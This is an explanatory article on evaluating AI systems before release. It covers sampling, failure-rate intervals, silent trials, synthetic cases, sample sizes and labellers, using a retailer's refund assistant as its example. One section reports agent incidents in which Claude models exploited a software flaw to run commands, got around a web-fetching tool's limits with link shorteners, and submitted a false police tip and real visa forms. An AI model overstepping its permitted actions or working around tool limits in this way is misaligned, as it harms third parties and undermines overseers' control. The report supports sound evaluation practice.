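| Policy exceptions | 13% | 120 | 12 | 10% | 260 |
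| Legal threats and suspected fraud | 2% | 80 | 16 | 20% | 80 |
| **All requests** | **100%** | **400** | **34** | | **850** |

Dividing 34 by 400 gives a pooled rate of 8.5%, which would sink the assistant. But the pooled rate has no useful meaning here, because legal threats and suspected fraud make up 20% of the sample and only 2% of production. The retailer has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of production:

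weighted failure rate = 0.85 × 3% + 0.13 × 10% + 0.02 × 20% = 4.25%

This matches the last column of the table, since 850 is 4.25% of 20,000.

A different draw of 400 requests would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from draw to draw. For each group, W is its share of production, p its failure rate and n the number of cases labelled:

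standard error = √(sum over the groups of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

= √(0.85² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200 + 0.13² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 120 + 0.02² × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 80)

= 1.09 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2.1% to 6.4%. If the retailer repeated the exercise many times, roughly 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula is a fairly rough approximation here because there were only six routine failures. The best estimate is below the 5% release threshold, but the interval extends above it, so these 400 cases don't yet show that the assistant meets the threshold. The retailer would need more labels to narrow the interval.

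The extra high-risk cases did not narrow the interval, because almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from routine requests, which make up so much of production. A simple random sample of 400 would have given a slightly narrower interval, about 2.0 points either side instead of 2.1. But from the extra cases the retailer learned that the assistant fails on 20% of legal threats and suspected frauds, its most expensive group, with an interval of roughly 11% to 29%. The limit for this group is 2%. The assistant fails less often than the human agents on routine requests and exceptions, where the agents fail 4% and 12% of the time, but ten times as often as they do on the cases that can end in a lawsuit.

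The retailer can also change the weights to estimate the overall failure rate for a different mix of requests. If late deliveries pushed exceptions up to 25% of requests and routine ones fell to 73%, the same three failure rates would give an overall rate of 5.09%, which is over the limit even though the assistant itself had not changed.

### Using records of the human process

The assistant has no production record yet, as is normal before a release. Logs of the current human process are usually the best substitute because they contain real requests in their real proportions, but they need some preparation.

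If an agent refunded an order in September, the database now shows it as refunded, so an assistant tested on it today would correctly refuse to refund it again. The retailer therefore has to restore each order to its state on the day of the request and hide the agent's notes and decision, which would reveal the answer. Conversations are harder to replay because the customer's second message in the log answers whatever the agent asked, and the assistant may have asked something else. The retailer can have a colleague play the customer using only facts from the record, but colleagues are probably more patient than customers.

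The retailer's old tickets also only record how customers behave with human agents. Some customers may try tricks on a chatbot that they wouldn't try on a person, and some who never bothered to wait on the phone may type a request at midnight.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The retailer's agents would handle requests as before. The assistant would receive a copy of each request, and the retailer would store the assistant's decision for labellers to judge later. The retailer receives 400 legal threats and suspected frauds a month, so it would collect 80 in about six days, though a full-month trial would better cover the usual variation in requests.

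Hiding the output protects the labels as well as the customers. If agents saw the assistant's decision before making their own, some would copy it, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the assistant was right.

A 2020 medical trial shows what problems this kind of test can reveal. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney when urine doesn't drain properly. Some infants recover on their own and others need surgery. The model used an ultrasound image to predict which kidneys would need surgery. The aim was to spare some children invasive tests.

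The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC) to measure how well the model ranked kidneys that needed surgery above those that didn't. A perfect model scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. Then, from August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without showing its predictions to the doctors treating them. Its AUC was 0.50 on 523 kidneys. At the cut-off the team had chosen, it flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

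The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91 to 0.92.

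Testing on more of the original data would not have revealed the problem, because those images came from the same source as the training images. The refund assistant could fail similarly if dates start with the day in the exported logs but with the month in the live order system. An on-time return might then look months late.

The recovery was less complete than the AUC suggests. In the second trial, the version that used only images caught 99% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but its specificity was 52%, down from 69% in the original test, so it wrongly flagged almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, but the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys from girls, and a model that missed one in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time.

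Hospitals have no agreed rules for such trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria for a silent evaluation. The great majority reported AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against what was actually true of the patients in the clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. This is a serious gap because an AUC needs a reference label for every case. If researchers took the labels from billing codes, for instance, a high AUC would mainly show that the model agrees with those codes.

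Tikhomirov and colleagues also found relatively little about how staff would work with the tools. The kidney team did look into this, timing the tool at under a minute per prediction and asking families what they thought about using AI in their child's care.

The review appeared in *Nature Health*. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden says that silent trials should eventually be a mandatory step in adopting medical AI. She has a stake in the question, since she co-wrote the kidney study and leads a project that is drafting guidance for such trials. Still, the model's performance fell from 0.90 to chance because of a file format, which is a strong reason to require them.

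It is unclear how often a silent trial would reveal something this bad. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) list many reasons why performance can change in use, including differences in patient mix, data recording and how clinicians work. But they found only 18 studies that met their criteria for evidence on medical AI after development, and the evidence from live use came mainly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology.

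A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the system. The retailer would learn what the assistant would have decided, but not whether a customer would have understood its explanation or argued with it.

### Synthetic cases

A new service may have no logs or live traffic, so the team has to invent cases, usually with an LLM's help. According to *AI Evals*, just asking a model for test queries produces generic, repetitive ones. The guide recommends choosing a few dimensions along which real requests vary, writing 20 combinations by hand, having a model produce more, and then using a separate prompt to turn each combination into a message.

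For refunds, the dimensions might be the reason for the return (wrong size, damaged or a change of mind), the delivery (on time or late) and the customer's tone (calm, angry or threatening to sue), which makes 18 combinations. Generating all of them covers the unusual ones, but the team may have to filter out some that make no sense. Having the model select combinations instead will produce more plausible ones but miss rare situations.

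If the retailer wrote ten messages for each combination, a third of its 180 cases would contain a legal threat, far more than in production. The retailer could weight the combinations by their real shares, if it knew them, but the messages would still be invented. An LLM playing an angry customer tends to write a fluent complaint with the order number in the first line, whereas real customers may forget the order number, attach a blurred photo or mention halfway through that the parcel was for their sister.

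*AI Evals* describes synthetic cases as especially unreliable for specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records, less widely used languages and dialects, groups of users whom the model may misrepresent, and fields such as medicine where errors do serious harm. It also warns against using them when nobody can check whether they are realistic. Real data are often hardest to get in these situations, so teams will be most tempted to use synthetic cases where they are least reliable.

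Synthetic cases are more useful when frequency doesn't matter. In the retailer's stress test of legal threats, for example, a single failure is informative even if the wording that caused it is rare. But a team with only synthetic cases can't show that the feature meets a release threshold.

### Private data

Refund requests contain names, addresses and card details, and the cases in a medical or legal audit are even more sensitive. *AI Evals* ranks the options for evaluating a system when reviewers can't freely read its traces. The best option is to use real data that reviewers are allowed to inspect, such as traces from customers who agree to share them. The next best is to have people who already have access do the checking, ideally as part of their normal work. A medical research tool could show a clinician the evidence behind each claim, and the clinician's corrections would become evaluation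 data. The third option is to redact or edit the traces, and the last is to use synthetic data.

The ranking changes a little if the goal is to estimate a failure rate. Customers who agree to share their data aren't a random sample, and those with something to hide will presumably refuse. Weighting the volunteers to give the three groups the right shares wouldn't help if honest customers agreed and fraudsters didn't. The second option keeps the sample random. It also suits the retailer because its senior agents see customer records every day.

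An outside auditor would probably have to work with edited records, and editing can remove information the test needs. If the software blanks out every date, nobody can tell whether a return was late. Moving all the dates in a case by the same number of days preserves the gaps between them, but the retailer would also need to supply the version of the policy that applied to the original order. Redaction tools also miss details they should remove, so a person with access to the original records should check their output. The retailer could also run the assistant on 50 requests before and after editing to see whether its decisions change.

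### Agents that act on real systems

Testing the refund assistant on past requests carries a risk that testing a summariser doesn't, because the assistant moves money. If the retailer ran its 400 cases through the live payment tool, customers could get a second refund for parcels they returned months ago.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this kind of problem in 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

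In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

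Another test used a practice version of a government form. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that when the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the real State Department website and submitted visa applications there, 20 in all. It submitted one in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

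Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence often makes an agent useful, so an auditor can't count on a written instruction to contain it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, and it has moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them.

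The retailer should therefore run its past requests in a closed environment, with a copy of the order database, an imitation payment tool, no real passwords or card details, and no internet access. It should also check that the environment is closed by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. In four cybersecurity incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

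A silent trial needs one more precaution because the assistant has to read live orders. The retailer can give it read-only access to them and send every payment, message and hand-over to the imitation tools.

Those imitation tools have to behave like the real ones. In the visa case, the trouble started when the imitation stopped working, so switching off the payment tool could lead the assistant to look for another way to pay. A payment tool that always succeeds would also be a poor test. Under one of the pass criteria, the assistant may announce a refund only after the payment goes through, and labellers can't judge that properly unless some payments fail. The retailer should have the imitation tool decline or delay payments about as often as the real one does.

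## How many cases to label

The retailer labelled 400 requests and still couldn't show that its assistant meets the 5% release threshold. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people need to review.

The number of cases auditors need to label depends on their purpose. Reading about 100 cases will usually reveal the common ways an assistant fails. Estimating how often it fails takes several hundred cases, or several thousand if the true failure rate is close to the maximum allowed.

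### Reading until nothing new appears

Researchers who analyse interviews say they have reached saturation when more material reveals nothing new. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reading about 100 traces, the first 30 by hand, before a team decides it has reached saturation.

A team should define "nothing new" in advance, because tired readers tend to decide early that they have reached saturation. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes a way to do this for interviews. The analyst counts the themes in a first set of interviews, then counts the new themes in each later batch and divides that count by the number of themes in the first set. A common rule is to stop when the result is 5% or less. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian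 care homes that used this method, the number of new themes from family carers fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth.

Suppose the retailer's agents note 20 different problems in their first 30 traces. The next three batches of ten traces add three, two and one new problems, or 15%, 10% and 5% of the original 20. By this rule, the agents could stop after 60 traces, 40 fewer than Husain and Shankar's 100.

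I would be a mistake to borrow the interview researchers' numbers as well.

 

*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one team that reached saturation by its twelfth interview with a fairly uniform group, and another that needed 20 to 40 interviews across several sites. But a long interview touches on many themes, whereas a trace may contain one failure or none. If a kind of failure occurs in a share f of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random cases is 1 − (1 − f)^n:

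| Share of cases with the failure | Chance of seeing it in 30 cases | In 100 cases | In 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

In a system that handles 20,000 requests a month, a failure that affects one request in 1,000 would happen about 20 times a month, but a team reading 100 random requests would miss it nine times out of ten. The discovery sample should therefore include varied and suspicious traces as well as random ones. Even then, saturation, the point at which new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure, mainly shows that the team has found the common failures.

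### Which interval to use

To estimate how often the assistant fails, the retailer needs a random sample and an interval around the result. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argued for intervals at a time when most benchmark scores were reported without them. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. For a single group of pass-or-fail results, the standard error from the previous section simplifies to √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is now the share that passes, and the 95% interval is calculated as before.

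This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The average of only a few results may not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true pass rates. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down when every case passes. After 20 passes out of 20, for example, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved that the system never fails.

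Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which needs only a little more arithmetic:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If 95 of 100 cases pass, the centre is 93.3% and the half-width is 4.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. The simpler formula gives 91% to 99%, too optimistic at both ends. The Wilson interval for the failure rate is 2% to 11%, so an assistant that fails 5 of 100 cases could have a true failure rate below half the retailer's threshold or more than twice it.

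Two other intervals are useful in an audit. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide for general use, but the extra width seems acceptable when a release depends on the result. A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which failure rates are plausible and updates it with the labels. It's more flexible and can handle a weighted average of several groups.

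| Situation | Interval |
|---|---|
| One failure rate from up to a few hundred independent cases | Wilson |
| One failure rate from thousands of cases, with plenty of failures | Any of them, since they nearly agree |
| No failures, or a limit that the organisation must not exceed | Clopper–Pearson |
| Several groups weighted by their share of production | Bayesian, with the same weights |
| Several cases from each customer or document | Bayesian, with a model of the grouping |

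The refund assistant's 400 cases belong in the fourth row. If we start by assuming that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, the Bayesian interval for the overall rate runs from just under 3% to just over 7%. The rougher standard-error formula gave 2.1% to 6.4%.

### When no case fails

If none of n cases fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 cases, the rate may still be 1%, because an assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300. For the retailer, a 1% rate would mean 200 failures a month.

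Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of harmful behaviour. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures. A system with no failures on AdvBench, a benchmark with 520 prompts, could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts, which is rarely practical if people have to check the answers.

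The retailer could have used the rule before labelling anything. Its limit on the failure rate for legal threats and suspected fraud is 2%, and it labelled 80 of these cases. Even if all 80 had passed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 3.7%, so 80 cases were too few to show that the assistant meets the limit. Showing that would take at least 149 cases, with no failures. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would pass all 149 slightly less than half the time.

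A harder test needs fewer cases. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a bad system fails a hard test 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time. Passing that test once is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts on which the bad system fails once in 1,000 and the good one fails half as often. The retailer's stress test of legal threats can therefore be fairly small and still detect a bad assistant.

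### Showing that the rate is below the limit

A release test can go wrong in two ways. It can pass an assistant that fails too often, or hold back one that is good enough. The retailer wants at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true rate is at the limit (a one-sided 5% test). It also wants an 80% chance of passing an assistant that is good enough, which statisticians call 80% power. If p₀ is the limit and p₁ the assistant's true failure rate, the number of cases it needs is roughly:

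n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

With a limit of 5% and a true rate of 3%, this is [(0.358 + 0.144) ÷ 0.02]², or about 630 cases. The assistant passes if labellers find no more than 22 failures among them, which is a rate of 3.5%. The number depends heavily on the true rate:

| True failure rate | Cases needed to show it is below 5% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 120 |
| 2% | 250 |
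| 3% | 630 |
| 4% | 2,700 |
| 4.25% | 5,000 |
| 4.5% | 11,400 |

When the gap between the true rate and the limit is half as large, the audit needs roughly four times as many cases. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same relationship for a test that checks the results as they come in. The retailer can't label 100 more cases at a time and stop as soon as the ordinary interval drops below 5%, because each check gives an assistant whose true rate is above the limit another chance to pass by luck. The retailer has to fix the number of cases in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

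The retailer can use a much smaller test if it tolerates no failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it takes 59. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 3% would get through 59 cases without a failure only 17% of the time, so the retailer would usually reject an assistant that meets the 5% limit.

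The retailer's best estimate of its overall failure rate is 4.25%, which puts it in the 5,000 row. At a hypothetical five minutes per case, labelling would take more than 400 hours. Improving the assistant may well take less work. If engineers cut the failure rate on legal threats and suspected fraud from 20% to 2%, which they need to do anyway, the overall rate would fall to 3.89% and the number of cases to about 2,200. If they also halved the failure rate on policy exceptions, the overall rate would fall to 3.24% and the number of cases to about 830. These numbers assume a simple random sample. Because 4.25% is only an estimate, the retailer should repeat the calculation with a few other plausible rates.

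*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends a sample size calculation before any study that compares systems, but acknowledges that time, money and the supply of cases often determine the sample size. Few studies of commercial medical AI seem to include such a calculation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 131 evaluations of AI products that analyse eye images and are approved in Europe, Australia or the US. Of these, 29 (22%) had a sample size calculation, and five of the 29 didn't reach the calculated size. Some of the other 102 may have been large enough, but readers can't tell what size of error they were designed to detect.

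### Each group needs its own number

The 400 cases give a reasonable estimate for all requests together, but a much vaguer one for each group. These are the Wilson intervals:

| Group | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval | Human agents' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 4% |
| Policy exceptions | 120 | 12 | 10% | 5.8% to 16.7% | 12% |
| Legal threats and suspected fraud | 80 | 16 | 20% | 12.7% to 30.0% | 2% |

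Only the third result is clear. The assistant did better than the agents on routine requests and exceptions in this sample, but both intervals include the agents' rate, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The number of cases to label in a group depends on how precise the estimate must be, and hardly at all on how large the group is. To estimate a 10% failure rate on exceptions to within three percentage points, the retailer needs to label about 380 exceptions, even though they make up only 13% of requests. Bowyer and colleagues similarly note that when a large benchmark consists of many small sub-tasks, the total number of questions is a poor guide to the precision of each sub-task's result.

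The retailer can't label this many cases for every product, language and courier, so it should choose the groups that matter before labelling. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten groups all had failure rates exactly at their limits, there would be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one passed.

### Several cases from one customer or document

The calculations so far assume independent cases. Two requests from the same customer, or ten questions about the same contract, tend to pass or fail together, so each adds less information than an unrelated case would. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error.

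Dividing the number of cases by the design effect from the previous section, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If the retailer took ten requests from each of 63 customers instead of 630 at random, and the correlation between one customer's requests were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The 630 requests would then provide only about as much information as 170 independent ones.

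The correlation between results from the same source is hard to guess. Qiu (2026) measured it on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. GSM-Symbolic contains school maths problems made from templates, so many differ only in details such as names and numbers. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. With 100 problems from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04.

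Qiu recommends measuring the correlation on earlier results, or on a pilot with several cases from each of at least 15 sources, and then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the maths problems, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to between 93% and 98%. Auditors can't always estimate the correlation from the final sample, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. The correlation also depends on the model, so a new model may need a new pilot.

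It's usually better to label cases from more sources than to label more cases from each source. With a correlation of 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten reduced the typical variation by only about 2%. The retailer's random draw from 60,000 requests will seldom pick the same customer twice, so it needs little or no correction. A team testing a tool that answers questions about contracts should consider how many contracts its sample covers before considering how many questions it includes.

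### Running the same case again

A team that is short of cases may be tempted to run each one five times and count five results. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs of each problem under each of two prompts. The variance of a score has two parts:

variance = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of problems

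More runs shrink only the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness, not the uncertainty that comes from which problems happen to be in the test. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating all 495 runs as independent results gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

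Repeated runs would help more with a model whose answers vary more than they did in the study by Zhou and colleagues, who used a setting that keeps randomness fairly low. In a theoretical example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across problems, a second run cuts the variance by a third and unlimited runs cut it by two-thirds. Zhou and colleagues advise doing two or three runs in a pilot to measure how much of the variance comes from differences between problems and how much from differences between runs, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

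The retailer has even less reason to repeat cases. A computer can mark another run of a programming problem, but an agent has to read every extra reply from the refund assistant. The retailer also has 60,000 requests, so it can easily find new ones. It should run each sampled request once to estimate the failure rate.

Repeated runs are still useful for consistency tests, such as the retailer's stress test of legal threats, but these tests may need many runs to give a precise answer. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, telling similar agents apart on a single task would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and the answer would have applied only to that task.

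### What a small sample can decide

People who build AI products often recommend far smaller numbers than these formulas produce. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because teams put off testing when they think they need hundreds. Early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which a small sample can detect. GitLab's *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* ask for at least 100 prompts for a low-risk feature whose quality is uncertain, and at least 500 test cases for a high-risk feature that the company is already confident about.

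Miller, by contrast, calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, under plausible assumptions and with 80% power. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different decisions. If a new prompt raises the pass rate on 40 tasks from 50% to 80%, the improvement is probably real, but 40 tasks are far too few to distinguish 95% from 96%. Because Anthropic's tasks come from known failures, even a large number of them can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in production.

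The number also varies between comparisons of the same kind. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find what share of a benchmark's tasks would have supported the same choice between two agents as the full benchmark. It took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Huang required the partial run to cover every group of tasks and allowed it to leave a comparison unresolved. The retailer's 400 cases also gave an unresolved result, which is more useful than a pass based on the 4.25% alone.

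A small sample is much more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. If 15 of the first 50 random requests fail, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 19% to 44%, and the retailer can send the assistant back to the engineers without labelling more cases. If only one of the 50 fails, the interval still extends to about 10%.

| Decision | Cases to label |
|---|---|
| Whether a change fixed a large, known problem | 20 to 50 that show the problem |
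| What the common kinds of failure are | About 100 varied cases, or more if new kinds keep appearing |
| Whether to reject a very poor assistant | About 50 random cases |
| Whether the failure rate is below 5% | About 630 random cases if the true rate is 3%, and 5,000 if it is 4.25% |
| Which of two similar systems is better | Often 1,000 or more |

Model judges may reduce the number of cases that people have to label. Labelling more cases won't correct for labels that are wrong in the same direction. If the labellers misread the refund policy, labelling 5,000 cases will only make the retailer's wrong estimate of the failure rate more precise.

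## Who labels and how the labelling is run

The retailer could ask four kinds of people to judge its 400 requests: domain experts, who are qualified in the subject of the requests; operations staff, who do the work now; outside annotators, who come from a labelling firm or a crowdwork website; and the development team, who built the assistant. At five minutes a request, one person would need about 33 hours. The costs below assume hypothetical hourly rates of $200 for a consumer lawyer, $35 for a refund agent, $15 for an outside annotator and $100 for an engineer.

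| Labeller | Knows best | Cost of 400 cases | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert (consumer lawyer) | What the law and the policy require | $6,700 | Passes a reply that is correct on paper but won't work in practice |
| Operations staff (refund agents) | Exceptions, workarounds and what happens next | $1,200 | Repeat the habits of the present process; may have a stake in the result |
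| Outside annotators | Whatever the rubric explains | $500 | Miss anything the rubric leaves out |
| Development team (engineers) | How the assistant works and where it tends to break | $3,300 | Excuse failures they understand; want to launch |

The groups overlap. A senior agent who helped write the refund policy is both a domain expert and a member of the operations staff, which makes senior agents a good choice for writing the criteria. Two of the five pass criteria need no labeller, because a program can read the trace and confirm that the amount and the card match the order record, and that the payment went through before the assistant announced it.

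The development team is most useful early on. According to *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), engineers catch technical faults such as failed tool calls, while product managers notice confusing replies and missing features. *AI Evals* adds that people without domain knowledge can find plenty of faults even in specialised products, such as a text-message chatbot that loses track of the conversation when someone sends several short messages in a row. Engineers should therefore help read the discovery sample, but they shouldn't label the confirmation sample, because they want the assistant to pass and can too easily explain away its failures.

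### What operations staff see

Refund agents know things that aren't in any policy document. For example, the courier may mark parcels as delivered when they reach a local depot, so the delivery date in the order record can be three days early. The payment system may be unable to refund an expired card, so agents send a voucher instead. Agents might also know that a refund to a closed account bounces two weeks later and the customer calls back angry. Without this knowledge, a lawyer could read the assistant's reply in any of these cases and find nothing wrong with it.

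Staff may also have more evidence than a model. In the child-welfare service described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), call workers saw a computer's risk score, but they also had the family's past records and the information from the call.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support agents labelled an AI system's suggested replies while serving customers, at about 11 cases a day each. One of their tasks was to flag knowledge that the system lacked, such as a practice that nobody had written down. In an experiment with roughly 2,000 cases, human reviewers and an AI model checked these flags against what the agents had told the customers. The flags were consistent with the agents' replies 76.5% of the time when agents made them during the conversation, and 63.9% when they made them afterwards. In one typical error, an agent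 told the customer the refund amount but forgot to flag that the system lacked it. For the other kinds of label, such as which of two replies was better, the delay made almost no difference.

The retailer could use this result in its silent trial. As agents handle each live request, they could note any fact they relied on that isn't in the order record or the policy. Labellers would later see these facts but not the agent's decision. Writing the notes would take time, though. Each of Airbnb's four labelling tasks typically took one to two minutes, or about an hour a day for 11 cases. Zhao and colleagues report that the agents who labelled stayed as productive as their peers, but warn that labelling could tire them if it went on longer than this short pilot.

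The retailer's agents bring their habits to the labelling as well as their knowledge. They get 12% of policy exceptions wrong, and an agent who wrongly refuses a certain kind of late return at work will probably mark the assistant's refusal as correct when it makes the same mistake.

Agents may also have a stake in the outcome, because the assistant could take over much of their work. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that workers hold back knowledge when they expect employers to use it against them. The fear has some basis, as they also describe a rollout to more than 5,000 support workers in which an assistant trained on successful workers' conversations raised average productivity by 15% and helped novices the most. An agent with this worry might fail borderline replies or not mention exceptions, while one who is tired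 of answering repetitive questions might be too lenient.

No published study seems to have compared operations staff with domain experts on the same AI replies, or measured how much a stake in the outcome changes staff's labels. The closest is probably *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026), which is about extracting facts from documents rather than judging replies. Hospital staff without clinical degrees, but with years of experience and training from physicians, had recorded eight facts about each stroke procedure, such as which artery was blocked. An AI model gave the same answers about 95% of the time. For each of the eight facts, the researchers took 20 cases where the staff and the model differed, and asked two senior stroke physicians and four medical students to decide from the reports which answer was correct. By their judgment,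 the model was right more often than the staff on seven of the eight facts.

The comparison was biased against the staff, however, because they had also used hospital tables with details missing from the reports, and the panel saw only the reports. A staff member who took the right answer from a table could therefore look wrong. The panel also never looked at cases where the staff and the model agreed, so it couldn't tell how often both were wrong. To find out whether staff labels are reliable, an auditor should have an expert check a random sample of them, using all the evidence the staff had.

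The retailer can do this cheaply by having someone with no stake in the assistant, such as the lawyer, label 50 of the cases the agents have labelled. If the agents fail many more of the 50 than the lawyer does, the agents' written reasons should show whether they are protecting their jobs or know something the lawyer doesn't.

### What lay raters miss

Outside annotators are usually not experts in the subject. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with experts on an AI model's replies to Reddit posts about personal troubles. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

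The researchers measured three qualities: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame). Endorsing can feel kind while making a quarrel worse. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme judged 60 replies without knowing which instructions the model had received or how AI judges had scored the replies. Lay raters, 94 American adults, used a simplified version of the same rubric, and about three of them rated each reply.

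| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the lay average and the expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity of the lay majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity of the lay majority | 59% | 80% | 86% |

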